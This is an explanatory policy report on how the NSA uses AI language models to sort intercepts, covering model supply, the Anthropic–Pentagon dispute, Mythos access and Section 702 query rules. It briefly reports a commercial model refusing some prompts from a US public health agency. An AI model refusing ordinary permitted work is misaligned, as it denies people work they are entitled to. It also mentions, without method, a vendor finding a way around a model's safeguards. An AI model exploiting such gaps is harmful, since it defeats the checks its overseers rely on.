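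The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate and its partners built a prototype with a similar aim, which uses a language model to label each sentence of a threat report with the attack method it describes. The Next Wave explains that the purpose was to reduce the strain on staff, and that having people label enough examples to train an older kind of software would defeat it. The first version still needs a person to review the labels, so it saves time only if reviewing a label is quicker than choosing one.

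But the agency lost knowledge as well as hours. The analyst who knows that "caretaker" means a network administrator may be one of the 2,000, and a model can't supply that knowledge unless someone wrote it down. In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, the intelligence scholar Robert Dover argues that analysts increasingly have to identify where the machine is making errors, and he worries that relying on it will erode their skills. Both concerns point to a need for people who could have done the work themselves.

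But long service doesn't guarantee good checking. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year of experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, probably because juniors sort such emails every day. A senior analyst who has stopped reading raw intercepts might be a worse checker than a junior who reads them all week. Recent practice may matter as much as rank, and a tool that does most of the reading would give everyone less practice.

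New staff may also learn less. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a subject well but had learned the least. The NSA is recruiting again, and its new analysts will need to learn to recognise a bad translation or an unreliable source. If experienced colleagues teach them by going through the AI's mistakes with them, this will take up some of the senior staff time that AI was supposed to free.

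## Which AI models the NSA can use

Companies build the most capable language models, so the NSA's tools will probably depend on which models those companies supply and on what terms. An agency can send its data to a company's online service, install the company's model inside a government network, or download a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers set during training).

| Way of running the model | Who can see the data | Who can change it or cut it off | How new versions arrive |
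|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | The agency and, depending on the contract, the company | The company | Quickly, but usually for unclassified work |
| Copy inside a government network | The agency and any contractor that runs the network | The agency, though the company can withhold the next version | More slowly, because each version has to pass security tests |
| Downloaded weights | The agency and any contractor that runs the network | The agency | As soon as the agency has downloaded and tested them |

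### Services, copies and downloads

An online service is the easiest to set up and gives the company the most control. The company can update the model at any time, block requests or close the account. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then worked on a fix, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An NSA analyst who asked about nerve gas or stolen passwords might get similar refusals.

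Federal agencies get new model versions fastest through cloud services with FedRAMP approval, the government's security clearance for cloud software. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public in July 2026, and DiMolfetta reports that federal customers could use them through one of these services by August. But FedRAMP covers only unclassified information, so the NSA couldn't use these services to process top secret intercepts.

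The NSA therefore needs a model that runs inside a classified network to process intercepts. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The California court described how this works, based on evidence the government did not rebut. After delivering a model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic's limits on use are therefore only contract terms.

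The drawback is delay, because developers can't patch a model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the department then test before anyone uses it. The court doesn't say how long these tests usually take. Suppose they take three months, the agency tests one model at a time, and the company releases a new one every two months. Analysts would always be using a model between three and seven months old. Approving a new supplier may take even longer, since Anthropic's top secret clearance followed 18 months of vetting.

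The delay may not matter much for simple triage. Huotala and colleagues found that newer models were only slightly better than older ones at screening research papers. The delay probably matters more for agents, which have to plan a series of searches. The agency would also have to measure recall and precision again for every new version, because an update can fix some errors and introduce others.

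If the NSA downloads a model's weights, it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It can train the model further on its own examples, and nobody can take the model back. The gpt-oss-120b model that screened papers on seven pathogens has downloadable weights. But the agency has to test and repair such a model itself, and a surveillance target can download the same model and practise fooling it in private.

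Copied and downloaded models both need computers inside the classified network. A company can share its chips among millions of customers, but the NSA would need enough chips for its own busiest hours. In the earlier illustration, a large model needed 90 chips to read one day's messages for a single question.

The NSA doesn't publish what it spends on such computers. The closest public sign is US Cyber Command's AI budget request, which jumped from $5 million for 2026 to $138 million for 2027. But the command's efforts seem scattered. One of its officials told Matishak that everyone was doing their own "home brew" projects.

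### Access to "all the models"

Tim Kosiba said in August that the NSA wanted "access to all the models" and added, "we're going to take advantage of that". He said the agency had used AI in various forms for decades, but called the new models' abilities a "transformative change". He also described many conversations with the companies that make frontier models.

Kosiba did not name the companies or models the NSA already uses, or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased system. He also did not define "access," which DiMolfetta points out could mean using a company's service, running a version inside a government network, or testing the security of classified networks. A colleague's permission to test a model does not by itself allow an analyst to use it on intercepts.

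With more than one model, the agency could find out which works best on each language or subject, and would have a replacement if it lost one. Kosiba's promise that people would check the models' output would apply to any model the agency chose.

### The June memorandum

Kosiba's aim follows from an order that President Donald Trump signed on 5 June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use.

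Agencies are to adapt commercial or open-source technology from a range of suppliers. They may customise technology or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and should share the results with other agencies where possible.

Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system their staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can do this through "contractual clauses or other means". Downloaded weights and copies inside a government network largely meet this condition. A contract for an online service can forbid the company to switch the model off, but the company would still be able to do it. The clause also doesn't oblige a company to supply its next model.

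The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against its policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become requirements in government contracts (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

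The accountability clauses bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads at every level remain responsible for this, and at the NSA the final responsibility would be Rudd's. The clauses add no outside check, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue, so someone whose messages an AI tool mishandled would have to rely on other laws.

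The NSA's director also has to help plan secure computing centres, set up exchanges of data and models between separate networks, and develop standard tests for national security AI. Those tests could be especially useful for triage if they let agencies compare models' error rates on the same material. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due by 3 September, so some of the rules for the NSA may be secret.

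Later documents may also call the technology "super intelligence", because Trump ordered the government on 29 September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still wrote "AI" in December. AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, but in a government document the term could now refer to ordinary transcription software.

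### Privacy and trust

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects mainly to the memorandum's removal of earlier safeguards. The Biden administration memorandum it replaced came with a framework for protecting rights, which banned some uses of AI, required extra scrutiny of others and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the new memorandum tells agencies to respect rights without explaining how.

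EPIC also criticises the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because US persons include many people who aren't citizens. The wording can't remove protections that Congress has written into law, and the memorandum requires agencies to follow the law. But an official who relied on that phrase alone could overlook permanent residents. EPIC published its criticism four days after the signing. Trump had given officials 90 days to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, which could restore some of the missing detail.

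The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published assessments by two of its fellows, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a large customer of technology it did not design and can't replicate. He sees the contract terms, the testing and the use of several suppliers as ways to manage that dependence.

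Nguyen thinks the memorandum establishes who controls a system once an agency has installed it. It leaves open whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides which surveillance is unlawful. He wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law and to pay for independent testing.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits. He supports holding commanders responsible for how they use AI, but doubts that people will trust this administration to follow its own rules. EPIC and Horowitz differ on how much the text changed, but both worry about how agencies will apply it.

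### Testing models before release

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It concerns how well models can hack, not how well they analyse intelligence. The order tells national security agencies to create classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other offices, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

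Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids turning this into a compulsory licence. The White House has told developers that the programme won't include models with downloadable weights.

The programme could give the NSA an early look at new models, but a month of security testing would not give its analysts a tool for reading intercepts. DiMolfetta notes that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had supplied a model through it.

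### The dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms for the department's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department and Anthropic were therefore not arguing about sorting foreign intercepts, which seems to be the work Imbordino described, although such intercepts can include Americans' messages.

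The dispute started in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

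Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts.

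In the memorandum that justified the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company had sought an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

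Anthropic's evidence about deployed copies addresses the fear of a sudden shutdown, but not the fear that a company might train something harmful into a model before delivering it. The department tests each model partly for this reason, though no test can cover every prompt. The same concern applies to other suppliers, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its argument that it could not trust the company.

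The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the related appeals case. Joel Thayer, a fellow there, argued that a company can't expect to become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, and the California court agreed that the department was free to do so. The lawsuits were about whether the government could also exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

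### The NSA and Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. On 19 April, two unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the NSA was using the model despite the designation. It was unclear how the NSA was using it, but other organisations with access were mostly looking for weaknesses in their own systems.

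In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. According to The Decoder's summary, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, about six Anthropic engineers were at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. It was unclear whether they took part in operations. The Pentagon's ban reportedly did not apply to the NSA's use.

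On 12 June the Commerce Department interrupted that access by imposing export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, which made it illegal to provide them to foreign nationals without a licence. Amazon had reportedly told officials that it had found a way around the models' safeguards (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic said the safeguards still largely worked and that it could easily fix the weakness. But it had no way to exclude only foreign nationals, so it cut off access for all users.

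Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people. One said that some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose access to Mythos 5, and the other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official, quoted second-hand, said the NSA's red teams, staff who attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had been authorised to use Mythos through Project Glasswing. The agency may have been using an online service, or it may have had a copy that it was no longer allowed to run.

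By late June, approved "trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, GovCon Wire reported. The Commerce Department did not say how many there were or how it chose them. By the time Kosiba spoke in August, the administration had lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA.

Senator Mark Warner said Rudd had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood and that the work was a controlled test of internal networks.

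In August The New York Times reported that the NSA was experimenting with versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. All these reports concern finding or exploiting weaknesses in networks, and none shows Mythos sorting intercepted messages. Skill at finding software flaws is poor evidence of how well a model would understand a phone call in a rare dialect.

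### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had acted under two different laws. A judge in California temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, saying it would not lightly override the department's judgement during an active military conflict.

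On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the supply-chain law at issue in that case. The judge pointed out that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Anthropic "we are very close here" about a contract.

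The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court found "ample support" for the label, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that a model might not work as the government wanted, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* recounts. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

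The courts were applying different laws, but they also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

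Unless the full court intervenes, the upheld designation stays in force, and the NSA's use of Anthropic's models will continue to depend on the agency's reported exemption, whose terms are not public.

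## Surveillance law and searches by AI

Surveillance law limits what any AI model the NSA uses can search and who can see the results. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333 cover most of the agency's foreign intercepts. Most of their search rules assume that a person decides what to look for. If software reads everything first, it may bring up an American's message even though nobody searched for that person by name. The published rules only partly cover that case.

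### Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

| | Section 702 | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the NSA can target | Foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad | Mainly foreigners abroad, and it can also collect in bulk with no particular target |
| Where it collects | Inside the United States, with the help of US companies | Mostly outside the United States |
| Who supervises | A special court approves the rules each year, but not individual targets | The executive branch alone |
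| What the public learns | Yearly statistics and some declassified court opinions | Very little |

To monitor someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government needs an individual order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, explains that by the 2000s many foreign targets were using American email services without ever entering the country, and the requirement increasingly protected them too. Congress responded with Section 702, which allows the government to monitor foreigners abroad without individual orders. Instead, the court approves yearly certifications that set the subjects of collection. It also approves each agency's procedures, including minimization rules, which limit how agencies keep, use and share information about US persons.

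The NSA may not target anyone in the United States or a US person anywhere. It also may not target a foreigner to monitor a particular person in the United States. But it collects both sides of a target's conversations. If an engineer at the Ohio valve maker wrote to the thief, the engineer's emails would enter the NSA's database without a warrant.

The NSA calls its collection of Americans' communications with foreign targets "incidental". The agency had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, but there is no public count of the Americans those targets wrote to, according to *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a Just Security article by Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute. Intelligence agencies say they can't estimate the number, but Patel says they refuse to.

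Under the minimization rules, agencies delete information about Americans that they find irrelevant and usually hide Americans' names in reports. They generally have to delete unreviewed data after about five years. But they can keep foreign intelligence indefinitely and pass evidence of a crime to law enforcement.

Executive Order 12333 allows much broader collection than Section 702. Patel cites SOMALGET, a programme in which the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and stored the recordings for 30 days. An American on holiday there could have ended up in the data without talking to a target. Patel thinks collection under the order almost certainly far exceeds collection under Section 702.

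The rules for this data are broadly similar to those for Section 702 but looser, and they vary by agency. A later order, 14086, extended some safeguards to foreigners from approved countries, and an internal NSA (2023) policy covers how the agency queries and keeps foreigners' personal information. No court reviews any of this, so the NSA could probably introduce an AI tool more easily with this data than under Section 702. Most of the agency's reports use no Section 702 information.

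### Section 702 after the lapse

Congress has to renew Section 702 every few years, and in 2026 it failed to do so. After the Senate rejected a three-year renewal in April, Congress passed a 45-day extension, which ran out on 12 June. Patel attributes the lapse to some lawmakers' concerns about an intelligence nominee and to old disagreements over reform. On the site Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) blames President Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill.

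Collection has continued because the law lets the agencies keep using a certification until it expires, and companies must still hand over data, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) on the community news site anoni.net. The government has not published the court's latest approval, but three unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) said it lasts until March 2027. If Congress hasn't acted by then, the court would presumably lack authority to approve another year.

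In November the Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to do this before the new Congress meets (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). One route is the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress has to pass anyway. Using it would leave the incoming Democratic majority out of the decision, and that majority would probably demand changes, according to Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. On 18 November it was still undecided whether the bill would include Section 702, and on 4 December the anoni.net article still described the law as lapsed.

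### What counts as a query

Section 702 defines a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" collected information that the agency has not yet minimized. It covers both the contents of messages and metadata, such as who wrote to whom. The NSA's *Querying Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) add three conditions for an ordinary query:

1. The person running it must be looking for foreign intelligence.
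2. That person must have a specific factual basis for expecting to find some.
3. The search must be reasonably tailored, so that it doesn't bring up unnecessary material.

Extra rules apply to search terms that are likely to identify a specific US person. Before using one to search the contents of messages, an analyst must give the NSA's lawyers a statement of facts and get their approval, which lasts up to a year. A metadata search requires the statement but not the approval. The NSA must keep a record of both kinds of search for at least five years, and the Justice Department later reviews each search.

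In the Ohio case, whether an analyst needs approval depends on the search term. The valve maker is a US person, as American companies usually are, so an analyst would need the lawyers' approval before searching the thief's emails for the company's name. Searching for the brand name of one of its valves would normally need no approval, just as the procedures exempt "Boeing 737", unless the analyst was using that name to find information about the company.

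Under the definition, a term can also be pieces of information that identify someone only in combination, so "the network administrator at the Ohio valve maker" would probably count even without a name. The procedures leave difficult cases to "a trained intelligence professional".

### Processing before the search

The NSA's procedures also list actions that do not count as queries. The most important of these for AI is processing, which includes putting data into readable form and any machine action meant to "identify, curate, label, or organize" it. Using a model to translate every message, or to label each one by subject, fits that description.

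An action no longer counts as processing, and loses the exemption, if it shows information to a person. The same is true if software produces information and makes "affirmative use" of it for intelligence analysis, even if nobody sees it.

The agency adopted this wording in 2023, and the surveillance court approved it. ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* describes processing as work, such as labelling or indexing, that happens before an analyst runs a query. According to the Texas note, the court reasoned that privacy concerns arise when someone inspects or uses Americans' information, and that preparing data for a search does neither. It gave the example of an algorithm that adds an American to a no-fly list, which would cause obvious harm even though no person had read anything.

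The court also approved a secret NSA system that automatically makes smaller datasets from larger ones. The smaller datasets were less likely to contain Americans' information, and analysts still had to run a proper query to see anything in them.

A similar CIA tool followed in 2024. ODNI (2024) says the tool makes processing more efficient without running a query, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the court's description of a "new capability" to help staff review large volumes of material. This is close to what Imbordino described. The Texas note suggests both agencies' tools probably resemble a search engine with a language model, but this is an inference from heavily redacted documents.

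### From a typed name to an AI agent

The published procedures do not mention language models. The table shows how their wording applies to four ways of finding the Ohio administrator's messages. The last two rows are an interpretation that the NSA's lawyers might dispute.

| Method | Is it a query? | Do lawyers have to approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst types the administrator's email address | Yes | Yes, to search contents |
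| An analyst picks the administrator from a list of the thief's contacts | Yes, if the filter retrieves messages, but not if it only sorts results | Yes, if it is a query of contents |
| A model labels all messages about stolen drawings and shows an analyst the top 50 each morning | Labelling is not, but showing the messages probably is | Only if the instruction points to a specific American |
| An AI agent comes across the administrator's address and searches for it | Yes | Yes, to search contents |

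Under a standing instruction, the model could read and label millions of messages overnight, including Americans', without making a query. In the morning, the software would use the label to retrieve 50 messages for an analyst, which is very close to the statutory definition of a query. The analyst would then need a specific factual basis. A known theft of submarine drawings seems sufficient. An instruction to show "anything important" is the purest form of triage, but it would be harder to defend because the analyst has no particular reason to expect anything.

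One of the 50 messages could be from an American whom nobody suspected. Because the instruction named no American, the search would have run without a lawyer's approval and would not appear in the count of US person queries. This can already happen with an ordinary keyword search, but a search for "drawings" finds only people who use that word, while a model can find people by the meaning of their messages.

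An AI agent raises a different problem because it reads the results of one search to choose the next. That seems to be "affirmative use" even if no analyst is watching, so each search would be a query. If an agent began with five searches and each search led to five more for two further rounds, it would run 155 queries. The procedures require "the person conducting the query" to have a purpose and a factual basis. An analyst could perhaps justify the first five searches, but can't know in advance what the other 150 will be.

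The Texas note concludes that current AI probably can't meet the requirement, because it would have to justify each search before seeing any protected data. This may be too pessimistic. An agent that has found a server's address in the company's own records can explain why the address matters before it searches the intercepts. The law might still require a person to adopt that reason. The agent would also have to wait for the lawyers whenever the next search term identified an American, so it would save less time than intended.

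### The NSA's automatic searches

The NSA has already had trouble with automatic queries. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* describes a system, its name redacted, that searched Section 702 data for selectors the agency was monitoring under Executive Order 12333. Nobody confirmed that each search met the Section 702 standard.

The executive order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than FISA does, so a valid target under one might not justify a search under the other. The government argued that internal policies made the two match in practice. It also said that suspending the automatic searches would "significantly degrade" the agency's ability to produce complete intelligence.

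The judge did not think the evidence fully supported the government's conclusion. The judge let the system keep running but gave the government until 1 May 2025 to explain how its policies satisfied all three conditions, and whether an American's identifier could end up among the search terms. An AI agent would raise the same questions, but it would also come up with some of the search terms itself.

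### The filter tool dispute

The closest known precedent for AI sorting is the "advanced filter function" in an FBI system, which was much simpler than a language model. It let staff pick a case file or a monitored account and see a list of the "participants" who had communicated with it, along with how often each one appeared. Staff could then select a participant and read that person's messages.

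Under the FBI's *Section 702 Querying Procedures* (2024), arranging the results of a search, for example by date, is not a new query, and the NSA's procedures contain the same exception. But an FBI filter that let users choose a participant was running new queries of raw data. Justice Department lawyers reported in February 2025 that choosing a participant sent that person's account back to the database as a search term. The FBI switched the filter off and promised to tell the court before turning it on again.

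All of that is in the March 2025 opinion, which the government released that September. The Justice Department told the court that it could not access past data that would show whether the queries had followed the rules. Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) calls this a systemic violation, because the FBI had not counted the searches of Americans, recorded reasons for them or obtained approval. The court did not use that description and found, on balance, that the agencies were likely to follow the law.

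The gap also makes the FBI's improved record harder to interpret. FEDagent's *FBI Use of FISA Database for U.S. Surveillance Drops while CIA's Rises* puts the FBI's reported US person queries at more than 120,000 in 2022, 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024. In one set of audits that the court cites, only 171 of 19,364 FBI queries, or 0.9%, broke the query standard. Neither the counts nor the audits can include searches that the system never recorded as queries, just as checking only the items a triage tool kept would miss any it wrongly discarded.

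On 17 March 2026 the court issued another opinion, which is still classified, so accounts of what happened come mainly from the press. According to The American Prospect (2026), The New York Times reported in April that the judge had objected to tools analysts use to process messages. The Brennan Center, citing the Times and The Washington Post, says the FBI had been using a second, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had such tools too. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also relying on the Times, says the ruling restricts using filters to examine particular people's messages.

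No public document describes the NSA's filters, and none of these accounts says the filters use AI. The reports also don't establish that the NSA misused the filters to look for Americans. But if choosing a name from a list is a query, choosing a name from an AI model's list of suspicious contacts probably is too.

The NSA has a better case for a tool that only reorders 3,000 messages an analyst has already retrieved. The procedures allow sorting by "attributes of the information retrieved", with date and time as examples. Unlike a date, a relevance score is a model's judgement about the message and not part of it, so the agency would have to argue that the score counts as an attribute. The secret opinion may already answer this question.

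The government has resisted releasing the FISA Court opinion. Leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed in the spring to seek declassification within 15 days, but the administration missed the deadline, as Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) reported in mid-May. The law separately sets a 180-day limit for reviewing such opinions for release, which ended on 13 September, counting from the ruling. The previous year's opinion came out after 178 days.

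On 29 October, *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accused the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. EPIC, the civil liberties group that criticised the June memorandum on AI, has since announced a lawsuit against the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to obtain it. The group argues that the programme continues only because of this court order, so Congress should be able to debate the order in public before restoring the law.

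### How AI could weaken the existing rules

Patel mainly argues that the privacy rules depend on limits that language models remove. The five-year limit on keeping unreviewed data works partly because analysts don't have time to review most of it. A model could read everything and write a reason to keep each item. A senior official would still have to sign off, but might be approving thousands of reasons.

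The court's 2025 opinion contains a small example of this problem. The FBI used automatic alerts to label messages, including a label for empty items. Its deletion software treated any labelled item as reviewed by a person, so some items may have stayed in the system too long. When the FBI investigated, it couldn't tell which labels a machine had applied. The court thought the intrusion was probably slight because the items contained little data. The same mistake would be much more serious if a language model labelled every message. The NSA could avoid this mistake by recording who or what applied each label.

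Deletion can also fail without any labels. A coding error in a 2020 update caused the FBI to keep about 72 million items past their deletion deadline. Staff opened 130,514 of them, and information from these went into 193 reports or other disclosures.

Patel also worries that AI could undermine masking, the practice of hiding an American's name in a report. Anyone who wants the name has to request it, which leaves a record. A model that reads several reports about the same person could identify them from the details without a request. The guess might be wrong and still affect which leads an analyst follows.

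Patel's example of a query is someone asking a model who is organising a protest. The model could find a person whose messages never contain the word "protest", without anyone typing that person's name. Patel writes that someone must enter an identifier to trigger the special rules for Americans. The NSA's definition is a little broader, since it includes descriptions that point to a specific person. But an analyst asking "who" is looking for someone they can't yet describe, so Patel's point mostly holds. The general rule would still require a foreign intelligence purpose, which an ordinary American protest doesn't provide. Patel doubts that this rule is enough protection, given how often the FBI has broken it.

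Patel's last objection is that intelligence standards require statements to be traceable to sources, and a model's statements aren't. This objection is stronger against a chatbot that answers from memory than against a tool that links each claim to an intercept. Patel accepts that such links might help, but points out that the government hasn't disclosed whether it uses them.

AI may also have difficulty applying a rule about relevance. Information about a foreigner counts as foreign intelligence if it "relates to" a threat, but information about an American generally has to be "necessary" to protect against it. In February 2025 the court rejected parts of the procedures for a new certification on drug trafficking because they did not spell out this distinction. Most ranking software measures something closer to whether information relates to a threat than whether it is necessary. A message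 in which an American complains about a cousin's drug dealer relates to trafficking, and a model could rank it highly even though the government doesn't need it.

### The case for letting machines read first

The government's basic defence is that it has already collected the data lawfully. CERL, a centre for law and ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes an official transparency report that describes a query as a "basic analytic step" in reviewing such data. CERL points out that the government doesn't know what an American's message contains until a query extracts it. That has been true when people read the messages, but a model that labelled messages on arrival would produce information about their contents before anyone ran a query.

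The surveillance court considers machine processing less intrusive than human review and thinks it may improve privacy. Suppose a query returns 3,000 messages and 5% of them involve Americans. An analyst who reads everything sees 150 messages involving Americans. If a tool shows only the top 200, and messages involving Americans rank no higher than others, the analyst sees about ten.

The benefit could disappear if analysts searched more because the tool made searching easier. With 15 times as many searches, they would again see 150 messages from Americans, perhaps from more people than before. Imbordino wants AI so that the agency can "triage so much more", which makes an increase likely.

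The Texas note develops this defence into a test it calls "human observability". Under this test, information harms nobody's privacy while it stays inside an automated system, and the law should apply when the system produces something people can observe, either a message on a screen or an action such as a no-fly listing. The note draws on the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who ties privacy intrusions to human observation but leaves AI searches out of that analysis.

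The test works well for a message that a model reads but ranks 5,001st, so that no analyst sees it. It is harder to apply when a private message affects other results. An agent might read an American's email, learn a nickname from it, and use the nickname to find a foreigner's message. The analyst sees only the second message, but the agent used the first to find it. By the note's logic, information has left the system, so the test would need to cover the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. An agency could check those steps only if the agent kept a full log.

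### Whether a search needs a warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which protects people in the United States from unreasonable searches, is the other limit. Every appeals court to rule on the incidental collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 has accepted it. The dispute, mainly between one of those appeals courts and the surveillance court, is about searching those messages afterwards.

In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held, in United States v. Hasbajrami, that each query about an American must be reasonable in its own right. It compared the database to a phone the police have lawfully seized but still need a warrant to search. After the case went back to the lower court, a judge ruled in February 2025 that such queries require a warrant. The lower court was the first to rule this way, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the case was on appeal for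 a second time in March 2026.

The surveillance court looks at the programme as a whole instead. It has repeatedly found that the targeting, querying and minimization rules together make searches reasonable without separate warrants. The Texas note agrees, partly because a phone can hold records of almost all of someone's life, while Section 702 data includes an American's exchanges only if they were with foreign targets.

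That argument weakens if AI can combine many small pieces of information. Each of ten messages to three foreign contacts may reveal little, but a model could use them together to infer someone's job, health or politics. If the agency also gave the model access to other data, such as records bought from commercial brokers, the combined information could come closer to what a phone contains. No public ruling decides whether a warrant is necessary when a model finds an American's message and a person reads it only later.

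### What the reform bills would change

The best-known proposal is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a 2026 Senate bill that would require a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' information. Patel and the Brennan Center support it. The Texas note points out that the warrant proposal responds to concerns more than a decade old, and that the debate over renewal has largely ignored AI.

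How a warrant requirement would affect AI searches depends on what triggers it. A requirement that applied only when an analyst typed an American's name would not cover a model that found the same person's messages by their meaning. The Brennan Center's April paper proposes requiring a warrant before "accessing" Americans' private communications, which would apply however a message was found. Under that rule, a triage tool could alert the analyst to a relevant message but hide its contents until a judge approved.

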